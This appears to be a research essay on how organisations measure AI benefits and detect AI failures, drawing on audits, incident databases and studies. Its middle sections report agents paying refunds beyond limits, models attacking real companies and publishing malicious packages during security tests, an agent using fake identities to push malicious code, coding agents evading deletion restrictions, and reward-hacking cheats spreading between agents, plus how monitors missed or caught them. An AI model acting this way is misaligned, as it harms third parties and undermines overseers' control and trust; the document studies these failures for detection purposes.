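Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had measured more than cost. According to a summary on the website Thom, Klarna reported in 2024 that with its AI assistant, resolution times fell from 11 minutes to under two, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customer satisfaction matched that of human agents. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

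In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had weighed too heavily in the company's decisions and that "what you end up having is lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the company was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. Meanwhile, according to ITPro, the cost of customer support had fallen and revenue per employee had improved.

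The assistant may have matched staff on customer satisfaction despite lower quality because it handled easier questions. Suppose that 70% of questions are easy, and that customers used to rate staff 4.5 out of 5 on those and 3.5 on the hard ones, for an average of 4.2. If the assistant then takes only the easy questions and also scores 4.2, it matches the staff's old average but does worse than they did on easy questions. The software writer Gergely Orosz, who tested Klarna's assistant, found that it recited documents and quickly passed him to a person. That would fit this explanation, but the reported results don't separate easy questions from hard ones.

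Klarna's change of course is weak evidence of a hidden failure. Siemiatkowski gave no figure for the loss of quality, and the new scheme had only two agents at the time. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first", and CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* also presents the change as a refinement of Klarna's strategy.

### Tasks completed by breaking a rule

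An *agent* is an AI system that acts through other software, for example by making payments or changing files. Breaking a rule on the way to a correct result can make an agent's benefit figures look better. Suppose the refund assistant needs a manager's approval for refunds above £200 but pays a valid £300 claim without it. The case takes less time than it would have with approval, and it counts as a success in every benefit figure. A reviewer or grader model that checks only whether the claim was valid would also mark it as correct.

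Three kinds of check can detect this sort of misbehaviour, and none requires the firm to know what the assistant saves.

The retailer can *compare action logs with permissions*. It lists what the assistant may do: look up orders, write to the customer whose claim it is handling, pay up to £200, and pay more with an approval number. A script then flags every logged action that matches no permission, including the £300 payment, which has no approval number. The log should come from the payment and order systems, because the assistant's own account may be incomplete or wrong. For the writing assistant, the firm could check the mail server's log, which should show no emails sent by the assistant if it may only draft them.

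A *reconciliation* matches two independent records line by line. Suppose the refund system shows 7,000 approved claims worth £140,000, while the bank statement shows payments of £140,300. The £300 difference is only 3p per request, far too small to notice in the average cost of a refund, but matching the records identifies the one payment that has no approved claim. Reconciliation can't detect a claim that the assistant wrongly approved, because the claim and its payment match.

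The firm can also set *fixed rules on what may never happen*. For instance, the refunds on an order must never exceed what the customer paid, and the money must go back to the original payment method. Software can check every case and either block a violation or alert somebody to it. Because no violations are allowed, the firm needs no baseline or statistical test. However, somebody has to think of each rule and write it precisely enough for software to apply, which excludes rules as vague as "treat customers fairly".

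### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, in some cases months earlier. This shows how misbehaviour can escape notice while an agent works on its assigned task. The models lacked the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, so the incidents aren't evidence of how often agents misbehave in business use.

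Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

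Anthropic found these incidents because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its test runs on 23 July and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the activity. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as severe.

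The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took beyond the limits of a security exercise, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and found no resulting real-world harm.

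| Incidents | When they occurred | When the tester found out | What revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three at Anthropic | Earliest in April 2026 | 23–24 July 2026 | A transcript review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Fourth at Anthropic | January 2026 | August 2026 | Gathering transcripts for an outside investigation |
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | An alert about unusual data leaving a test system |

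AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They could recognise the traffic as suspicious without knowing how well the agents were doing in the exercise or how valuable the test was. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the exercise could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

Anthropic had relied largely on the test environment's configuration to contain its models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 2% sample would have had an 11% chance of including at least one of the six. A rule that a sealed test machine may never connect to the internet could have triggered an alarm at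 the first connection.

Permission checks also require clear permissions. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic now asks outside testers to list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to give the same limits to a monitor that can end the exercise and alert a person. Anthropic's own new monitor blocks an action before it runs if a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access.

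A model's account of its own conduct is a less reliable basis for monitoring than a rule about network connections, which does not depend on the model's explanation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September, after further tests, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When Anthropic ran newer monitors on the old transcripts, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. One set of monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the malicious package because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

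Agents also act against instructions in ordinary use. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts shared on X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In some, coding agents got around restrictions on deleting files, and people lost important data. The incidents include both open disobedience and concealment. The method finds only behaviour that users noticed and posted, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is or how much went unnoticed.

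### Misbehaviour that spreads between agents

A firm that assumes its many agents fail independently can be badly wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows experimentally that one agent's misbehaviour can affect the next.

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one automatic test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. Agents could cheat by breaking this rule and pass the test, submit correct code and fail it, or report it as faulty. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see a shared record of their colleagues' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

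A firm that judged these teams by the share of work passing its tests would have seen that share rise as cheating spread, because every correct solution failed those tests. The tests also encouraged the cheating. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, agents copied it far more often when it was recorded as accepted than when it was recorded as rejected.

Catching a cheat did not fully undo its influence on other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. How quickly a firm detects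 cheating therefore affects how many agents it has to correct, as well as how long one agent misbehaves.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours and no work was labelled. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Seeing honest colleagues fail may explain some of that gap, since it also led some agents to cheat in a separate experiment. The experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw are stronger evidence that cheating spreads.

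The results may not apply to every system. About four-fifths of the 20,111 agents used a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

If misbehaviour does spread, it becomes easier to find only after it has done more damage. If one agent out of 256 is cheating, checking five at random has about a 2% chance of finding it. Once 30% are cheating, the same check has an 83% chance of finding at least one cheater.

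Spreading also makes a sampled review less informative, because agents in the same team tend to behave alike. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of agents checked in each team, and ρ is the correlation between teammates' behaviour, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always act alike. Suppose staff check all 20 agents in each of ten teams and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 10.5, so the 200 checks give only as much information about the overall rate of cheating as 19 independent checks. If staff instead check one agent in each of 200 teams, they get as much information as 200 independent checks would give, provided the teams don't share records with one another.

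## Who finds AI failures, according to incident records

Anthropic and OpenAI both learned from users' complaints that their models had got worse. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 AI incidents from public databases and found that outsiders had discovered 95% of them. Firms probably detect a larger share of their AI failures than this figure suggests, because failures that they catch early seldom enter public databases.

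### How a failure becomes a database entry

The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) count 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. They describe how incidents reach such a database as a funnel with six steps: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The case of the refund assistant that refuses every claim for one brand of kettle could drop out at any step.

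The funnel loses every failure that nobody notices at the *detection* step. Each kettle customer, for example, may assume that their own claim was weak. Firms can miss far more serious events, even when they collect data to evaluate their products. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford received data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed its data-collection programmes to transmit crash data. It learned of one crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when investigators contacted the company. Telemetry may also capture only part of an event. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, notes that a company may quickly learn that an airbag has inflated without knowing whether anyone was hurt.

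*Attribution* means recognising that AI was involved. A customer who gets a polite refusal may think a person wrote it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can see the pattern, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the problem.

The *recording* step requires somebody to create and keep evidence of the failure. If the retailer deletes chats after 30 days and the customer took no screenshot, a journalist who hears about the kettles in the spring may find no evidence to report.

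Incident records probably omit most of the failures that firms find themselves, because firms do not disclose them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) points out that engineering fixes and changes to monitoring usually stay in internal documents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers can trace a user's complaint to the activity logs of the conversation involved, while outsiders cannot.

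Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in their filings. This low rate is weak evidence of what they knew, because filings have to cover only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies were also less likely to have mentioned the relevant type of risk in earlier filings when they had only deployed the system (24% of incidents) than when they had only supplied it (58%).

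*Capture* depends on the press and on volunteers. The OECD monitor collects news articles, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The AIID accepts submissions from anyone, but 123 named contributors sent in 84% of them. Most of those contributors seem to submit articles they happen to come across, so novel and emotive stories are more likely to be recorded. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a report can take months to appear in a database. The process can also overcount incidents, because the OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window and may treat a follow-up published a week later as a second incident.

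The last filter, *scope*, is especially relevant to who finds failures. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to normally leave out routine downtime and errors that never get beyond testing or private drafting. The AIID accepts near misses only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The database would also normally exclude a case where a built-in payment limit blocks the refund assistant from paying £5,000 for a £20 kettle. So even a firm that published every such success would add few entries to the AIID.

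Other collections define incidents differently. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the OECD's definition requires actual harm, while the AIAAIC Repository includes events that could have caused harm. The same firm could therefore look better or worse depending on which database a researcher used.

Together, the filters can keep almost all failures out of incident records. Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm, and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers extended OpenAI's published figures to other chatbots and estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These estimates are rough, but each is more than 300,000 times the number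 of entries for that year.

The number of entries is also a misleading measure of the trend. It rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds. Far more people were using chatbots for this kind of support, so the estimated share of such conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%.

### The finding that outsiders discover 95% of incidents

Mumtaz and colleagues started from 1,365 AIID records and kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to how organisations govern AI after deployment. They removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. Internal monitoring detected 24 (5.0%) of the remaining 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the other 456.

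It is unclear how reliable this division is. The paper lists the detection method as part of each record, but the AIID's current guide does not include it among the incident fields that editors fill in. The information may have come from a linked classification or from the text of news reports, and the paper does not explain how the researchers settled doubtful cases. A news report may also describe how the public learned of a failure without mentioning that the firm's engineers already knew.

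Mumtaz and colleagues' main claim is that monitoring is strongly associated with compliance, and they suggest that organisations invest in it first. They used software to score each incident for signs that the organisation had followed nine provisions of two European laws and a voluntary American framework. One provision, Article 72 of the EU AI Act, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Of the internally detected incidents, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others.

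The association is partly circular because the compliance score for Article 72 combines the detection method with a search for words about monitoring. An incident that internal monitoring detected therefore counts as evidence of monitoring. The two groups would get different scores even if monitoring made no difference to how firms treated their customers or responded to failures. The paper reports a highly significant statistical test on these scores, but the test cannot remove this circularity.

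Mumtaz and colleagues find some reassurance in the American framework, under which 95.8% of internally detected incidents scored well, compared with 58.1% of the others. But that score also includes evidence of monitoring, so it is not an independent check. It may even use the same evidence as the Article 72 score. The Article 72 percentages correspond to 21 incidents in one group and 24 in the other, for a total of 45, or 9.4% of the sample. The study found continuous monitoring under the American framework in exactly the same share of incidents.

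A low score is also weak evidence that a firm had no monitoring, because a reporter covering a chatbot's bad advice has little reason to describe the company's dashboards. Many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so firms had no duty to comply with it at the time. Mumtaz and colleagues say they are not making legal judgments, and warn that the AIID probably misses incidents that firms resolved before they became public.

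### Failures that no monitor revealed

Bajaj studied *evaluation blindness*, her term for cases where no installed monitor revealed a failure. She calls it incidental if a missing monitor, such as a filter for personal data that nobody had switched on, would have caught the failure, and structural if the system's own signals could not have revealed it.

Her example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. Part of a formula needed a separate value for each token, but the code used the average over the whole sequence. The usual measures of training progress all looked normal. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification, a source outside the training run.

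Bajaj compiled 50 incidents to see how often AI failures are silent. She took 36 from court documents, regulators, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press, and constructed the other 14 from anonymised patterns of failure in businesses. Of the 36 verifiable incidents, 19 (53%) were silent.

| Bajaj's class | Verifiable incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
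| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 30 days |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 | 5 days |

The contrast between infrastructure and evaluation fits what ordinary IT monitoring can and cannot detect. The overall figure is much less certain. With 36 incidents, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 68%, and that interval assumes a random sample, which these incidents are not.

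The silent incidents also include five evaluation failures, which Bajaj counts as silent by definition because the measuring equipment that would detect them is itself broken. Of the other 31 incidents, 14 (45%) were silent. The paper's abstract instead describes operational failures as the class that is silent by definition, but none of the verifiable incidents are operational failures.

The label "silent" is also hard to reconcile with the median detection time of three days that Bajaj reports. Her definition requires both discovery by people and a delay of weeks to months. If more than half of the incidents had taken weeks to surface, the median would also be weeks. She must have labelled some incidents silent because people discovered them, however quickly, or left some detection times out of the median.

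Bajaj classified all the incidents herself, and nobody else checked which ones she labeled silent. A second expert classified 20 of them and agreed with her every time, but received only the definitions of the six failure classes, so the agreement doesn't cover whether an incident was silent. Bajaj also argues that the result is robust because the share of silent incidents stays at 52% when she adds the 14 constructed cases. She wrote those cases herself, so they are not independent evidence.

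Some of the 36 cases are weak evidence about how firms monitor AI. One is Horizon, an accounting system introduced at the UK Post Office in 1999, which most people would call ordinary software. In another, a New York lawyer filed a brief with six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. That error got through because no lawyer looked up the citations, and no firm's monitoring system was involved.

Bajaj's more useful finding for a deploying firm may be that most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures went undetected for incidental reasons. She gives no count, but if she is right, firms could detect many of these failures with existing methods.

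### What engineers' own reports show

Engineers' reports should avoid some of the filters, because they do not depend on a journalist's interest. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 such reports on systems with at least two interacting AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that writes answers from them. Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from the public postmortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 came from anonymised reports by a small number of businesses.

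In 51% of the incidents, the system passed every health check while its output was wrong. Engineers took 4.2 days on average to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

Of the three studies, this one gives the most direct evidence of how much longer silent failures last. But it reports only averages, and one very slow case can raise an average substantially. If nine failures each took a day to detect and the tenth took 33, the mean would also be 4.2 days. The paper does not separate the open-source incidents from the business ones either. Issue trackers record problems developers have with software they build on, whereas a firm's records cover its own service.

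Two researchers coded how each failure was detected, but their paper doesn't report how many were found by users, staff or automatic monitors. It reports only that users discovered some of them.

The sample includes only incidents that had a documented root cause and that either visibly affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. This excludes bad answers that a quality check blocked and merely logged, which are the fastest detections, and failures that nobody ever noticed. The true average could therefore be shorter or longer than 4.2 days.

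The similarity between Paul and Nandy's 51% and Bajaj's 53% is not strong confirmation, because the two studies define silent failures differently. Bajaj classifies a failure by how people discovered it, while Paul and Nandy classify it by what the health checks showed. A failure that passed every health check but triggered a separate alarm for answer quality would count as silent in Paul and Nandy's study but not in Bajaj's.

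In one reported case, a firm might have detected a failure sooner from a drop in its system's similarity scores. The system converted questions and documents into numbers, then retrieved the documents most similar to each question. A scheduled job switched to a new model for converting the documents, while questions still went through the old one. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

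The business could have detected this fault, because the falling score was already available. In their laboratory tests, Paul and Nandy used an automatic check that required an average similarity above 0.62. Each system needs its own threshold, but a similar check would probably have caught this fault within hours. The business would have needed to know the system's usual score, but not to estimate what the system was worth. Checks of this kind caught 73% of silent failures in the laboratory tests, although the researchers had planted the faults themselves in a single test system.

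### How selection can hide good detection

Suppose AI systems at a group of firms fail 1,000 times in a year. The firms catch 900 of these themselves, and outsiders discover the other 100. Of the failures that the firms catch, 1% become public, perhaps because an engineer writes a blog post, compared with 30% of those that outsiders discover.

| | Failures | Share that become public | Database entries |
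|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the firm | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Discovered by outsiders | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 39 |

Outsiders found 30 of the 39 failures in the database (77%), although the firms caught 90% of all failures, including those not in the database. Collecting more records would not correct this discrepancy. With ten times as many failures, the database would have 390 entries, and outsiders would still have found 77% of them.

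The same reasoning shows how little the 5% found by Mumtaz and colleagues reveals. Let r be the number of times likelier a failure is to become public when an outsider finds it than when the firm does. In the example, r is 30. The study found 24 internal detections and 456 external ones, so the corrected share of failures that firms found themselves is

24r / (24r + 456) = r / (r + 19)

| r | Share of failures that firms found themselves |
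|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 30 | 61% |
| 100 | 84% |

Nobody knows r, and it surely differs between a bank and a social media company. If r is at least 1, which seems a safe assumption, firms found at least 5% of the failures that anybody found. The public record alone does not support a more precise estimate. Internal records can look very different. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* analysed Microsoft's records and found that monitors had reported 61.7% of the generative AI incidents.

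Both kinds of record leave out failures that nobody noticed. If the firms in the example had another 500 of those, they would have caught 900 of 1,500 failures, or 60%. The database would still have 39 entries, and the firms' own records would still list 900 caught failures. Because of selection, firms can look worse at catching failures in public databases than they really are, and better in their own records.

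Comparing the same database over time avoids part of the problem, since a constant bias affects both periods equally. Suppose the firms go from catching 900 of the 1,000 failures to catching 950. The database would then have about 25 entries instead of 39, and outsiders would account for 61% of them instead of 77%. But that share can also fall because firms become more open. If they still caught 900 failures but published 5% of them instead of 1%, there would be 45 internal entries and 30 external ones. The outsiders' share would drop to 40%, and a researcher who looked only at percentages would wrongly conclude that the firms had become much better at finding failures.

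Public records are most useful for individual cases. The two BlueCruise crashes show that a large manufacturer with data from its cars can fail to notice a death for weeks, and that holds however the cases were selected. A collection of such cases can also show which monitors were missing and how people discovered the failures. Estimating the share of failures that a firm detects would require a count of all its failures, including those that neither the firm nor the public found.

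New reporting rules will help only a little. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents has fields for both the start date and the date of detection, so regulators could calculate how long detection took. But the rules cover only serious incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities receiving the reports have no mandate to combine or publish them.

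## Whether the same organisations lack both

To find out whether weak benefit measurement and weak failure detection occur together, a researcher needs information on both from the same organisation, ideally about the same AI system. Public incident records rarely contain either. Government auditors are better placed, because they can demand internal documents and ask about results and risks at the same time.

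### Two gaps in one inventory

*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), comes close to a direct test. The court asked 70 Dutch government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the past five years. They listed 433, of which 120 were in use and 167 were current experiments.

The organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use (35%) and 72% of the experiments performed worse than expected, as expected or better. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, one possible reason is that nobody had set goals in advance. The organisations had not weighed the risks, or did not know whether they had, for 155 of the 287 systems in use or under trial (54%).

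The court did not publish a table that combines the two answers, so it is unclear whether the same systems lacked both. Its totals put only loose limits on the overlap. Since 72% of the experiments is about 120 systems, results were unknown for about 162 of the 287.

| Systems in use or under trial | Smallest possible overlap | No link | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results unknown and no known risk assessment | 30 | 87 | 155 |
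| Only the results unknown | 132 | 75 | 7 |
| Only the risk assessment missing | 125 | 68 | 0 |
| Neither gap | 0 | 57 | 125 |

All three columns fit the published totals. In the first column, organisations know the results only of systems they never assessed for risk, whereas in the last, they don't know the results of any system they never assessed.

Even a large overlap could have a harmless explanation, because new experiments may lack both results and a risk assessment. An experiment that has just begun has no results yet, and several organisations said they would weigh the risks only when they took a system into use. The overlap could therefore come from experiments, with no link between the two gaps among systems in use. It is even possible that every system in use had a risk assessment, since the 155 systems without one could all be among the 167 experiments.

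A risk assessment also differs from failure detection. Most of the assessments concerned privacy, and the methods the court lists range from quick scans to a business case, which is usually about benefits. An organisation could complete any of these before launch and never check the AI's answers afterwards. The court did not verify what the organisations told it.

### When almost every system lacks both

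The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) covers results and monitoring for each of 14 AI models that the tax office built and deployed between July 2023 and May 2024. One of them predicts which small businesses have left income out of their returns. The auditors found no evidence that the tax office monitored any model's effect on outcomes such as staff hours or revenue. The tax office had developed technical performance metrics for one model.

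| | Technical metrics developed | No technical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Business outcomes monitored | 0 | 0 |
| Business outcomes not monitored | 1 | 13 |

The tax office monitored business outcomes for none of the 14 models, and 13 of them also lacked technical metrics. Because outcome monitoring did not vary, the table cannot show whether a model with monitored outcomes would have been more likely to have technical metrics too.

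The auditors also looked for evaluations and found an evaluation of only one model. The audit gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether this was the model with technical metrics. If it was, the two practices coincided perfectly, although this would happen by chance one time in 14. Otherwise, the table gives no sign of a link.

The 14 models are also closer to one observation than to 14 independent ones, because they all came from the tax office, which had no policy for monitoring or evaluating its models. Staff had already identified the lack of a central register as a shared cause in their planning documents, because it made it difficult to tell which models worked well and which needed retraining or retirement. The office planned to have a register and performance monitoring fully in place by December 2026.

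Some of the gaps have other explanations. Ten of the 14 models were unsupervised, meaning they find patterns in data that has no labelled correct answers. The tax office told the auditors that it was difficult to develop technical metrics for these models. All 14 had been in use for less than a year, which is a better explanation for a missing evaluation than for missing monitoring. The office also kept such poor records that the auditors had to extract officials' mailboxes, so staff may have made some checks without recording them.

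### Differences within one organisation

The gaps in measurement and detection at the Australian tax office differed between AI systems, so they were not fixed traits of the organisation. Two older models select work expense claims for staff to review, and the office tracked their financial results and strike rates. The strike rate, which is the share of completed reviews that led to a change in at least one claim, was 97.86% for one model and 99.60% for the other in July 2024.

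A completed review helps with both tasks because it shows how much money the model helped to recover and whether the model selected a case that needed no correction. But the strike rate leaves out false claims that the models failed to select. The tax office had established baselines before it introduced the models in 2021, but its regular reports did not compare results with them. A manager reading those reports could see that the strike rate was high, but not whether the models had raised it.

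The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a public health service for former members of the armed forces. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers two general-purpose chat tools that staff use to draft clinical notes and summarise patients' care. VA could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work, so it could not estimate their total benefit there. It also could not identify records written with AI, which made it hard to trace errors to the tools. A label on those records would have helped with both problems. In a preliminary memo in January, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) had already warned that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI.

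VA was meanwhile piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. Its safeguards for the scribe included testing before deployment, ongoing performance checks and user feedback. Staff used the chat tools for much the same work. Of 135 prompts they had shared with colleagues, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing notes.

Only the scribe had safeguards because VA had classed it as "high-impact", a category for which federal policy requires them, while VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. A general lack of skill at VA cannot explain this difference. The review does not report how many of the scribe's errors the safeguards catch or what VA gains from the scribe, so the case shows that detection practices can vary within an organisation, but not how they relate to benefit measurement.

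The Netherlands Court of Audit warned that Dutch organisations also had an incentive to rate a system as minimal risk, because that spared them the strict requirements of the EU AI Act. Three organisations placed their fingerprint-comparison systems in three different risk classes, although they may have used the systems for different purposes.

### Surveys that link measurement with risk work

Surveys cover far more organisations than audits do. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 respondents from "AI high performers" with 1,429 others. Respondents from high performers were twice as likely to report that their organisations had defined processes to quantify AI's impact. Their organisations were also working to mitigate more risks, including unauthorised or unintended actions.

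The first result follows partly from the definition of a high performer. To qualify, a respondent had to attribute at least 5% of earnings before interest and taxes to AI and describe its value as significant. A respondent whose firm has never measured its gains from AI will find it hard to give such a figure.

Suppose that 450 of 1,500 firms measure the impact of AI, and that measuring makes no difference to what they gain. In both groups, 10% of firms actually gain 5% or more, which makes 45 firms that measure and 105 that do not. All 45 report their gain, but only 35 of the 105 can give a figure for theirs. These 80 firms are counted as high performers, and 45 of them (56%) measure impact, compared with 405 of the other 1,420 firms (29%). The high performers are about twice as likely to measure impact, although measuring has not increased any firm's gains.

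Gartner's definition of a high performer has the same circularity, and the EY-Parthenon figures concern costs and confidence, not failure detection.

McKinsey's second result concerns risk mitigation, which also differs from detection. A £200 payment limit reduces the damage the refund assistant can do, but it doesn't reveal wrong refusals. High performers may also work on more risks because they use AI more. They were 2.7 times as likely as other firms to be scaling non-coding AI agents, and a firm with no agents has less reason to worry about unauthorised actions.

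Even if both results held up, they would be very weak evidence about whether the two practices occur together, because only 6% of the respondents compared were high performers. Suppose that 56% of high performers and 29% of the others measure impact, as in the example, and that 50% of high performers and 30% of the others work on a particular risk. If the two practices are unrelated within each group, 32% of all firms that measure impact will work on that risk, compared with 31% of firms that don't. Measuring impact and working on a risk can therefore be almost unrelated across all firms, even when high performers are much more likely to do each.

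*The State of AI Reliability* (Sekuj, 2026) offers more limited evidence on the question. It reports on a survey of senior data and AI executives, most of them at firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. Organisations that governed data and AI under one framework were more than 1.9 times as likely to be "very confident" in measuring business impact as those with no formal AI governance. Monte Carlo, which ran the survey with *CDO Magazine*, sells monitoring software and so has an interest in the result.

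The comparison links governance with confidence, but a firm can have both without a baseline for measuring benefits or a working way to detect failures. In the survey, some 19% of organisations had a unified approach to monitoring data and AI systems, while 9% monitored neither. Comparing how well these two groups measured business impact would have been more informative, but Sekuj does not report this.

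### Size, skill and habit

If a survey found that firms with good benefit measurement were better at detecting failures, the cause might be that large firms can afford both. Suppose that among 100 large firms, 60% measure benefits well and 60% detect failures well, while among 100 small firms both figures are 20%. Even if the two practices were unrelated within each size group, they would be correlated across all 200 firms.

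| | Large firms | Small firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Good only at measuring benefits | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Good only at detecting failures | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Good at neither | 16 | 64 | 80 |

Across all 200 firms, half of those that measure benefits well also detect failures well, compared with a third of the rest. This link disappears when large and small firms are analyzed separately. Firms that do neither well are the most common group overall, but that alone does not establish a link.

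Larger organisations have got further with AI. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, 54% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion reported scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third at smaller ones. But large organisations can still lack good oversight, as the gaps at VA and the Australian tax office show.

General management habits may matter more. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Onderzoek naar de digitale rijksoverheid* (2025), a presentation to the Dutch senate, reports that the government had not assessed the risks of two thirds of its cloud use. That share is even larger than for AI, so the missing AI risk assessments may reflect how the government handles new technology in general.

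Canada's tax agency paid little attention to accuracy even when human agents answered the questions. Auditors phoned the agency 167 times between February and May 2025 for the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*. Agents accurately answered only 17% of the general questions about individual taxes, yet accuracy made up less than 9% of their performance scores. The agency measured satisfaction, but it surveyed callers from under 2% of answered calls and left out people who never reached an agent, according to a passage of the audit quoted in Daily Hive's *Canadians calling CRA face delays, often given wrong info, auditor general finds*.

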